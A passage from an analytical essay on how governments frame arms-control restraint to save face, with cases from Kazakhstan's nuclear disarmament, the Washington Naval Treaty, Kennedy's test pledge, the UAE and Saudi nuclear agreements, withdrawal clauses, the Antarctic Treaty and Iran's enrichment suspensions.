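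After the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan was left with what the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes as the world's fourth-largest nuclear arsenal. Hundreds of weapons went to Russia, according to NTI's *Semipalatinsk Closure at 30* (2021). President Nursultan Nazarbayev presented giving up the weapons as part of a vision for a young country, and over time his government built much of its foreign reputation on that decision. In The Astana Times' *First President Nazarbayev's Legacy*, an interviewee calls the closure of the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site a rallying point for building an independent state. Nazarbayev started the ATOM Project against nuclear testing in 2012, and its petition gathered more than 312,000 signatures, according to another Astana Times article, *The International Day Against Nuclear Tests*. In a speech on the closure's 25th anniversary, *Remarks by President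 of Kazakhstan Mr Nursultan Nazarbayev at Plenary Session* (2016), he said Kazakhstan had been the first to cut the "Gordian knot".

Other governments went along with this account. On December 2, 2009, the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to make August 29 the International Day against Nuclear Tests, as the Government of Kazakhstan recalls in *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the closure* (2021). The vote is a very clear example of an audience conferring status, but it required little of them and came 18 years after the original decision, so it could not have influenced it. Most of the other evidence comes from Kazakh officials and the Kazakh press, and it shows more about how hard the government worked on its reputation than about how much weight that reputation carries abroad.

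Kazakhstan also received benefits of more practical value. The IAEA helped it convert the scientific facilities at Semipalatinsk to peaceful uses. The United States paid for much of the dismantling, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia gave Kazakhstan security assurances. Because of these inducements, it is not possible to say how much the reputation alone influenced Kazakhstan's decision to disarm.

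The reputation may matter more for keeping the limit than for accepting it. Kazakhstan made the anniversary a national holiday in 2019. The next year Nazarbayev's successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, credited the closure with reducing the threat of proliferation, as Majeed (2020) reported in *Kazakhstan President says closure of nuclear site reduced proliferation threat globally*. Any later president who wanted nuclear weapons would have to disown part of the country's founding story. This suggests the limit could pass the fourth test, survival of a change of government. A president who had campaigned against the policy would be a better test, though, because Tokayev was Nazarbayev's chosen successor and had no quarrel with it.

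### Who can use the formula

Nixon's boast about Johnson resembles the "Nixon to China" argument, which scholars later named after his 1972 visit to Beijing. According to this argument, a hawk can make peace with an adversary more easily than a dove can, because nobody suspects the hawk of being soft. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dove would have to offer something extra to do the same, usually more defense effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. They call this extra the ratification premium.

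They begin with a formal model in which each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could consume. If the country devotes a share m of its resources to the military, and its rival devotes a share n, a politician's payoff is

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

where g measures how much he cares about the international stakes. Hawks have a high g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival spends 0.1 and the country spends 0.2. A politician with a g of 0.9 thinks 0.2 is exactly right. One with a g of 0.4 would prefer 0.1, so he would like to halve the military's share even if the rival cut nothing.

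Senators find it hard to believe a dovish president who says a deal is safe. The president knows better than most of them whether the rival will keep its side. If he is a moderate or a moderate hawk, they can infer from his signature that the deal is safe, because otherwise he would not want the cuts. (An extreme hawk will not sign anything the rival would accept.) A committed dove might sign whether or not the rival will comply, so senators look for a signal from a colleague who specializes in defense. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators, and they can ask for something in return for an endorsement.

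A treaty endorsement from a hawkish specialist in the Senate remains informative even if everyone knows that the president gave something in return. The specialist would demand more for endorsing an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so other senators can judge the treaty by how much the president gave. The president could avoid giving anything by proposing smaller cuts that the specialist already accepts, or he could propose deep cuts and risk defeat.

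Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress approved them all, though two not until 1990. Democrats signed six, and Congress approved four. With so few agreements, the difference is not statistically significant, and vote counts don't show what a president gave up to get the votes. The researchers therefore used archives and interviews to compare two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

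| Agreement | President | What he offered for support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber and other defense increases | Senate approved both parts 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | Defense increase of about 4 percent | Carter withdrew it in 1980 |
| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush | Very little | No senator voted against |
| New START (2010) | Obama | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization | Senate approved it 71–26 |

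Nixon made his offers mainly to the Joint Chiefs, and Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined to do" what it offered them anyway. But Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defense and who wanted real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent in the military budget, when Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted in public in July 1979 and announced about 4 percent in December. Within weeks the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and no plausible increase could then have persuaded senators that the treaty was safe.

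Obama promised $80 billion when he submitted New START and added more than $4 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterm elections. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, turned against the treaty anyway. Obama left the money in place and won over Bob Corker, another conservative Republican.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. New START included a new inspection system that senators could question, while SORT relied on an existing one, and Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties. Republicans also had partisan reasons to deny Obama a success, and Kreps and colleagues admit they cannot separate this motive from sincere distrust of the treaty.

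Presenting restraint as leadership can make it harder for a dovish president to win support for an arms agreement at home. Carter had promised in his inaugural address to move toward eliminating all nuclear weapons. Obama shared that goal, and Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that a president who believed in it could not be an effective negotiator. A speech that wins a president admirers abroad may therefore convince senators whose votes he needs that he would have accepted any terms.

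A leader who has made a prestige pledge is better placed than Carter or Obama to convince people that a limit is safe, because everyone knows he wanted the technology. But the pledge also makes a reversal embarrassing, and a leader who cares enough about winning will not sign a limit at all.

### How the premium can undo the restraint

The premium usually takes the form of military effort because other favors would look bad. A senator who endorsed an arms treaty in return for a new highway could hardly claim he had judged it on security grounds. But defense spending offsets some of the treaty's cuts. If a treaty reduces military effort by 10 units and the hawkish specialist would tolerate a reduction of only 6, he can ask for 4 units of new effort elsewhere, so that the country's total effort falls by 6.

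Kreps and colleagues point out that a dove can keep his reputation for cutting arms while delivering fairly hawkish results overall, because voters are unlikely to notice. In a Pew survey just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

It also matters where the money goes, because spending close to the limited activity can leave a country better prepared to expand quickly if the limit ends. Obama's $85 billion went to the upkeep and renewal of the nuclear force whose deployed warheads the treaty limited. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered, but a rival might object more in a technology where civilian investment quickly adds to military strength.

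### Giving up what nobody wanted

One objection to both cases is that leadership language works only when a state gives up something it did not want. Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons were of doubtful use, and Nazarbayev closed a site where testing had already stopped. Neither man had promised greatness in the technology he renounced. Nixon recalled that the subject had been "considered taboo" during his eight years on Eisenhower's National Security Council. In the model from the first section, the material loss (L) was low and the audience cost (A) was close to zero, so almost any wording would have been enough.

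Governments do not start out knowing which weapons they don't want. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the United States had spent 25 years on its biological weapons program, which had only just succeeded when Nixon ended it. The other agencies supported keeping only defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs did not. Officials came to think little of the weapons during a review that Laird had proposed because he expected public criticism, and they considered the political damage from keeping the weapons as well as the military benefits. Soviet leaders had access to the same kind of weapon and kept it. Whether a state wants a weapon depends partly on how having it will affect the state's reputation, and leaders can change that effect by presenting restraint as leadership.

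Presenting restraint as leadership works mainly for capabilities whose value is in doubt, where a gain in standing might be enough to persuade a leader to give them up. Neither Nixon nor Nazarbayev gave up anything that his own government agreed it needed and a rival was still building. A leader in that position would get little comfort from the world's admiration and would first ask what the rival was giving up.

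## Making restraint reciprocal, conditional or temporary

In reciprocal restraint ("we stop because they stop"), a leader can say that nobody is falling behind because the rival is giving up the same thing. Negotiators often fail to distinguish this from conditional restraint ("we stop as long as a condition holds") and temporary restraint ("we stop for now"), but each gives the leader a different claim to make at home and other governments something different to verify.

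| Formula | What the leader can claim at home | What others must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | The rival is giving up as much as we are | What each side holds and builds |
| Conditional | We can resume as soon as the condition fails | Whether the condition still holds, and whether anyone has resumed |
| Temporary | We have postponed the program and can return to it | Compliance until the date, and how fast each side could restart |

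### The Washington Naval Treaty

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference on November 12, 1921, by naming the warships the United States would scrap, and then the ones he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. Its text, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives its aims as maintaining "the general peace" and reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", which politicians could cite as easily in Tokyo as in Washington.

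The tonnage limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 were harder to defend in Japan. The treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Japan had sat among the great powers at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, but had failed there to get a clause on racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant. Now many Japanese saw the ratio as a public ranking that put their country below the United States and Britain.

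Japan's navy also had a strategic objection. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 70 percent of the American tonnage, the US fleet would be 1.43 times as strong (1/0.7), and Japan could expect to hold out. At 60 percent, the US fleet would be 1.67 times as strong (1/0.6), and by the navy's reckoning Japan would lose. Japan's delegates therefore asked for a ratio of 10:10:7.

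Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted 60 percent anyway. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, making it less of a threat to Japan. Moderates at home also feared what an arms race would do to the economy. The United States could outbuild Japan, so without a treaty the ratio would probably have been worse for Japan.

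Two concessions made the treaty easier for Katō to defend. Article XIX, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, committed the United States, the British Empire and Japan to keeping their fortifications and naval bases in certain Pacific territories as they were. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would have no strong base near Japan, so Japan's 60 percent would count for more in its own waters. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, goes further, saying the article made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

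The other concession concerned the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping because he considered it unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete, and the ship was popular there, partly because schoolchildren had given money toward it. To satisfy Japanese opinion, the conference let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap an older ship instead. This reduced the amount of disarmament, because to preserve the ratio the United States finished two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones.

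Both concessions, an unfortified Guam and a battleship with 16-inch guns, also had material value even if nobody was watching, so they were partly side payments in the first section's sense. Without them, the reciprocal wording might not have been enough.

The tonnage limit was fairly easy to check without inspectors because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign observers could watch. Other governments had more difficulty seeing what was happening on remote islands.

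### How the ratio became a grievance

Japan's gains from the Washington Naval Treaty were less visible than the 5:5:3 ratio it had accepted. The ratio fit in a newspaper headline, but it was harder to explain why an undeveloped harbor at Guam made up for it. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, had opposed the ratio from the start, and officers who shared his view formed what historians call the fleet faction. Katō Tomosaburō, who had the standing to answer them, died in 1923.

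The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and smaller warships. Japan was allowed nearly 70 percent of the American tonnage in these classes overall, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the treaty over the objections of the Navy General Staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. By 1934 Japan was demanding an equal ceiling, which Britain and the United States refused. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The next naval treaty was signed in London in 1936. Its preamble, as printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names only the American, French and British heads of state.

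The Depression and the seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also contributed to the break by strengthening the military in Japanese politics, and a more flattering ratio might only have delayed it. The limit still lasted almost fifteen years, through several changes of government in all three countries, which is a respectable result on the fourth test. But reciprocity is a poor face-saving formula when the agreement publicly ranks its parties. An equal ceiling would have been easier to defend in Tokyo but much harder to defend in Washington and London, because the American and British navies had more than one ocean to cover.

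### Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests

A government can make a conditional pledge alone, without bargaining over numbers. In *American University Commencement* (June 10, 1963), Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban and pledged, effective immediately, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (quoted in Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). He said the United States would not be the first to resume, and added that the pledge was no substitute for a treaty.

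At home, Kennedy could say that he had kept the option to test, because a single Soviet test would free him to resume. The condition was also easy to check, since atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris that other countries can detect from outside the testing state's territory. Meanwhile, preparations for testing continued. According to Office of the Historian records, officials met on June 18, eight days after the speech, and made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at Johnston Island, a Pacific test site. These preparations made the threat to resume believable. The United States also gave up little at first, because it was still preparing to test and had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests the previous November.

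Two years earlier, the United States and Britain had tried a reciprocal offer. On September 3, 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and Macmillan's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (1961) proposed that all three governments stop atmospheric tests immediately and urged Khrushchev to cable his acceptance. He turned the offer down. Accepting would have meant cutting short a test series at the public request of his opponents. The 1963 pledge asked for no reply, so Khrushchev could go along with it without accepting anything. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Cuban missile crisis had come in between and the Soviet Union had by then completed its own tests.

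Soviet leaders seem to have liked the wording. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet government broadcast a full translation and let its press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. By then the two sides were close to a formal treaty, which they signed with Britain on August 5. The treaty left out underground tests, so it did not need inspections on Soviet soil. The limit passes the second test because the negotiators confined it to what each side could detect from outside. But this also let both countries keep testing underground, which they did for more than 25 years.

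Some critics thought the Americans were settling for too little. The New York *Herald Tribune*, quoted in Papers Past's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, said that the United States and Britain would now accept even an "unpoliced" agreement. The condition that had made the pledge easy to announce became a selling point when the treaty went to the Senate. Kennedy assured Senate leaders that the United States could resume atmospheric tests "forthwith" after a Soviet violation and would expand its detection facilities.

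Read literally, "other states" meant any other country. China tested a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, and France resumed such tests in 1966. If the pledge had still been the only limit, either event would have released the United States from it. A leader who adds a condition to reassure his own hawks should consider how many other governments can trigger it.

Conditions can also serve as threats. Saudi Arabia has renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, but in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) quotes similar statements by two of his foreign ministers. The prince's statement may sound strong to Saudis, but it also shows neighboring countries that Saudi restraint depends on an event Saudi Arabia does not control.

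### The cuts of autumn 1991

President George H. W. Bush went further than Kennedy, announcing actual reductions before he knew how the Soviet Union would respond. On September 27, 1991, he said that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would act on its own but challenge the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar cuts. Bush announced more cuts the following January, and Boris Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day.

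Most of the American initiatives were not strictly conditional. Koch notes that only the proposals for a dialogue and for the agreement that became START II required Moscow to reciprocate. Moscow and close US allies learned of the plan only hours before the speech. Koch's earlier case study of the initiatives (2012) describes how crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases taxied their bombers away from the alert areas on September 28. By the end of that day, no American bomber was on alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

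Bush could tell Americans that he had chosen the cuts himself, without bargaining with Moscow. Gorbachev's authority had been shrinking since hardliners tried to overthrow him in August, but he could present his own cuts as an equal's response rather than compliance with an American demand. The method was also quick. The US stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, partly because of other decisions, and Koch finds no other period in which it fell by so many weapons so fast.

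Verification was the weak point. Each side could see whether the other's bombers were on alert, but neither had agreed to let the other count the short-range warheads in its depots. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised, and the two governments had no procedure for settling the matter. The cuts also depended on unusually good relations and on weapons that both militaries could spare. A government that feared its rival was hiding a program would need more assurance than public pledges.

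### Equal terms for the United Arab Emirates

For a smaller state, the embarrassing comparison may be with a neighbor. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel on its territory while its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States was in force. Either process can produce material for a bomb. The UAE was the first US partner to accept this obligation in a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs such agreements. Americans came to call these terms the "gold standard", a label that usually also covers the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

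The United States and the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009 and then reopened it, mainly to add a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Yet the revised text, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) with the documents sent to Congress, describes the renunciation as the UAE's "voluntary decision" and cites the country's own 2008 policy paper. The UAE could therefore say that it was carrying out its own plan. It still needed protection against looking foolish if a neighbor later got the same reactors without the ban.

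In an annex to its civil nuclear agreement with the UAE, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in its agreements with other Middle Eastern countries without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries received better terms, the UAE could ask for full details and then for consultations on "the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality. The US–Egypt agreement of 1981 had contained a similar provision.

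If a neighbor gets more permissive terms, the clause entitles the UAE only to consultations, a weaker right than most descriptions suggest. Another article of the agreement requires both parties to consent to any amendment, so the United States can consult and then refuse. Kassenova writes that the agreement "permits revision" in that case, and an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post says that the UAE "could renegotiate". The opinion article also says that the UAE threatened to renegotiate in 2015, after the nuclear deal that let Iran go on enriching. The clause probably did not cover that deal, since the United States was not agreeing to supply Iran with nuclear technology.

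A US–Saudi agreement has put the promise under more direct strain. After the White House announced a framework for cooperation in November 2025, the two senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican James Risch and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, both said any agreement must meet the gold standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The agreement signed in July 2026 doesn't meet that standard. It opens a path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the substitute safeguards apply only to sites where the two countries cooperate. Risch nevertheless said in July that he agreed with the crown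 prince that the deal would benefit both countries, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The administration's answer, in a memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), is that the agreement creates a legal pathway but does not oblige the United States to transfer enrichment technology. On that view, Saudi Arabia has received only a study. This reading seems too narrow, because the clause compares "terms and conditions", and the UAE's terms ban enrichment outright while Saudi Arabia's leave it possible. The UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol before it could receive any American nuclear exports.

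The UAE may have trouble verifying that its terms are equal to Saudi Arabia's, as promised. The Arms Control Association reports that two side letters to the Saudi agreement remain classified, and the 2009 clause promises details only as far as US law and agreements with the other state allow.

President Trump tried to add a condition after the deal was signed. The day after he announced it, he posted that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states had recognized Israel. The text contains no such condition. A Saudi official replied, "It was signed. So nothing to renegotiate," according to FDD (2026), a Washington research group. A condition that one side adds in public after signing fails the third test, because the other government has to deny it to its own people.

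As of December 3, 2026, the Arab Gulf States Institute expected the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to enter into force later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). It thought Democrats, who had won both houses of Congress in November, could still make implementation difficult.

Saudi Arabia also argues for equal treatment, saying that the gold standard treats members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unequally, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other members do not face. The Arms Control Association expects the Saudi terms to make Iran less willing to accept a long suspension of enrichment (see the next section).

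The 2009 clause has an avoidable flaw. When a neighbor gets better terms, equality can be restored if the neighbor accepts a stricter limit or the UAE gets a looser one, but the text mentions only an amendment to the UAE's own agreement. One exception can therefore spread across the region. A better clause would have required the United States to seek the same ban from every later partner, or to compensate the UAE without weakening the ban.

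### Sunset dates and withdrawal clauses

A leader who cannot get equal terms may still accept a temporary limit. In the London treaty of 1930, the parties agreed "not to exercise their rights" to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Each navy could tell its supporters that it had only postponed the ships.

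A limit with a sunset date ends unless the parties act to keep it, while one with a withdrawal clause continues until a party acts to leave. The Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, although it is often described as expiring in 1936. According to the text at the National Library of New Zealand, it would have continued past that date if nobody had given two years' notice, so Japan had to end it openly.

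This difference matters most when a new government dislikes the limit. It must take a public step and accept the blame if it uses a withdrawal clause, but it can wait for a sunset clause to end the limit. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter (2018) already thought an extension less likely. A new American president agreed to one in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Temporary limits can also become permanent. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

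Since 1963, the usual withdrawal clause in arms control has allowed a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The test ban treaty and the NPT both require three months' notice, and the NPT also requires an explanation to the UN Security Council. Because the state itself judges whether the events are serious enough, a leader can tell opponents at home that no foreign court or rival can hold the country to the limit in an emergency.

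The objection is that such a limit binds only governments that wish to keep it. The United States used such clauses to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and North Korea cited one in 2003 when it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The wording that reassures the first leader may even help a later one defend leaving, because "extraordinary events" resemble the new information that made reversals less damaging to leaders in the survey experiments.

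Defenders of exit clauses reply that many states would never join a treaty without one. Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, which allows withdrawal, and only North Korea has announced that it is leaving. States that mean to cheat have little use for an exit clause, because using it would alert everyone. The Soviet Union could have lawfully withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention but stayed in and violated it. Removing the clause would not have stopped the Soviet weapons program, but inspections might have exposed it.

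An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a leader thinks an agreement has an 80 percent chance of leaving him 2 units better off and a 20 percent chance of leaving him 12 units worse off. Without an exit, its expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.8, so he refuses. If he can withdraw in time to limit the loss to 3, the value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, and he signs. But the other governments can withdraw too. If doubts that they will stay reduce his gain in the good case from 2 to 0.5, the value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and he refuses again.

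Which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on how much warning the other parties get. The notice period should be at least as long as they need to respond. Two years' notice was useful for battleships, which took about four years to build. Three months was tolerable for atmospheric tests because the United States stayed ready to resume testing. Three months would be far too short if a state could gain a decisive lead within weeks of leaving, a problem that also arises with the exit terms proposed for AI agreements.

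Negotiators can also make leaving slower and more public without forbidding it. The Washington treaty required all the parties to hold a conference within a year of any notice to leave. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the next month. The conference did not save the limit, but by then Britain and the United States had had more than a year to plan for its end.

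## Keeping a right on paper and not using it

Some governments find it harder to concede their right to an activity than to give up the activity itself. A sunset date or withdrawal clause settles when a state may resume the activity, but not whether the state had a right to it. A reserved right lets a state keep a legal or claimed right on paper while agreeing not to use it, so its leader can tell critics that he gave up nothing in principle. The United Arab Emirates did something similar when it called its renunciation of uranium enrichment a voluntary decision.

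### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the late 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims and thought they were entitled to make their own. No treaty that decided who owned what could have satisfied all nine countries. In December 1959 the nine and three other governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which left the question of ownership open.

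Under the first paragraph of Article IV, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), nothing in the treaty amounts to "a renunciation by any Contracting Party of previously asserted rights of or claims to" territory. Parties also keep any "basis of claim", a provision that covered the Americans and the Soviets, and their positions on whether to recognize anyone else's claim. Under the second paragraph, "no acts or activities taking place while the present Treaty is in force" can support a claim or count against one, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

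The second paragraph removes a reason for breaking the limit. A government that expects its claim to weaken through disuse will want to plant flags and build stations to maintain it. In Antarctica, its claim stays the same whether or not it does these things.

The limits themselves are specific. Article I bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, and Article VII gives each party's observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent. Because sovereignty was unresolved, nobody could agree whose courts would try an inspector accused of a crime. Article VIII avoids the dispute by making observers and exchanged scientists answerable only to their own country.

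The Antarctic Treaty passes all four tests from the first section. Argentina and Britain can each still tell their citizens that the same peninsula is theirs, and the treaty survived their 1982 war. But Antarctica had little military value, and no party had a rival close to gaining an advantage there, so the treaty's wording has not had to restrain a government that badly wanted to do what the treaty forbids.

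### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

The NPT of 1968 contains the most disputed reserved right in arms control. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), "nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right applies without discrimination, but parties must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons.

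This wording helped governments without the bomb defend the treaty at home. They were accepting a ban that exempted five other countries, and Article IV let them say that the ban covered only weapons. But unlike an Antarctic claim, this is a right most parties mean to use. It becomes a reserved right only when a state agrees to leave part of it unused.

Article IV does not mention enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Iran reads the right as including enrichment, and Iran Daily's *International agreements as ...* cites Article IV as explicit recognition of an "inalienable right". American governments have generally answered that a state can use nuclear energy without making its own fuel. The text supports either reading, because "production" could mean making fuel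 or only generating power.

The condition attached to the right is also open to argument. The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005 and 2025. Those obligations fall under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article IV makes the right conditional only on conformity with Articles I and II. Iran can therefore claim that it kept the right despite both findings, while its critics can say that a state that hides nuclear work has not shown that the work is peaceful.

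### Argentina, Brazil and the "peaceful" explosive

In the 1960s and 1970s some governments hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals or release natural gas. Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire any nuclear explosive, but Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions carried out by other countries, at a charge that excludes research and development costs.

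Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s and maintained that they were entitled to peaceful nuclear explosives. In an agreement signed on July 18, 1991, they agreed to forgo such explosives for as long as there was no technical way to tell them apart from weapons. The IAEA made the text available to its other member states as *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*.

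With that reasoning, neither government had to admit that it had wanted a bomb or that its neighbor distrusted it. In theory, the right would return if engineers found a way to build an explosive that could not serve as a weapon. Since nobody expects that, the limit is permanent in practice. The condition is much safer than the one in Kennedy's 1963 pledge, because no third country can trigger it.

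The technical argument was already sound when both governments were rejecting it. *Decisión política, no problema técnico* (Januário, 2024) treats dual use in the two countries' rapprochement as a matter of political decision. By 1991 both had civilian governments, and neither wanted to pay for a race with the other.

The limit is clear and other states can check it. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists the banned acts as testing, using, making or acquiring "any nuclear explosive device", which includes devices meant for peaceful purposes. Argentina and Brazil began reciprocal inspections after a joint declaration in November 1990. The 1991 agreement set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run them, and in December another agreement added the equivalent of full IAEA safeguards. Both countries kept their civilian nuclear programs, and Brazil still enriches uranium.

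### Iran's voluntary suspensions, 2003–2005

Iran is the hardest test of a reserved right because it wanted the ability to enrich uranium, had built much of that capability in secret and faced adversaries who thought it wanted a bomb. Its leaders had also made enrichment a matter of national pride.

In October 2003, a little over a year after Iran's secret program came to light, Britain, France and Germany got Tehran to agree to a suspension. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, quotes the wording in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026): Iran "decided voluntarily to suspend all uranium enrichment" activities. Iran later claimed, Acton writes, that it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, as long as it did not enrich the gas. The Europeans thought the suspension covered both.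 The agreement collapsed in less than a year.

The Europeans accepted the word "voluntarily", which allowed Iranian officials to say that nobody had ordered them to stop. The dispute was over the term "enrichment activities", which determined what Iran could still do.

A second agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, defined the suspension in more detail. It described the pause as a voluntary measure to build confidence and not a legal obligation, so Iran clearly kept its claim to a right to enrich. Iran also agreed to negotiate a longer agreement with "objective guarantees" that its program was peaceful. According to Acton, the Europeans believed that only a permanent end to enrichment could provide such guarantees. Iran would not give up what it regarded as a right, and in August 2005 it resumed converting uranium.

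Unlike the arrangement in Antarctica, a suspension meant to build confidence implies that it will end once there is enough confidence. The Europeans wanted it never to end, so every month that it succeeded brought a dispute over ending it closer.

### One text, two descriptions: 2013 and 2015

The interim deal that Iran and six powers reached in Geneva in November 2013 did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. It called for a final agreement under which Iran would enjoy its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT and run a mutually defined enrichment program with practical limits. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the powers had accepted their right to enrich, while Secretary of State John Kerry told Americans that the text did not recognize that right.

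The third test in the first section is whether each side can accept the same words. Here each side could accept the words but not the other's description of them, and both governments tolerated the contradiction. They could do so because Iran's obligations were the same whichever man was right. Iran had to stop enriching above 5 percent and deal with its more highly enriched stock. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, a policy brief for the monitoring site Iran Watch, point out that Iran had to dilute half of its 20 percent uranium to 5 percent at once.

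The final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set numerical limits on Iran's uranium enrichment. For 15 years Iran could enrich only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The parties stated that these terms set no precedent for other countries or for rights under the NPT. This statement works much like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, since it stops anyone from using Iran's compliance as evidence about what the NPT requires.

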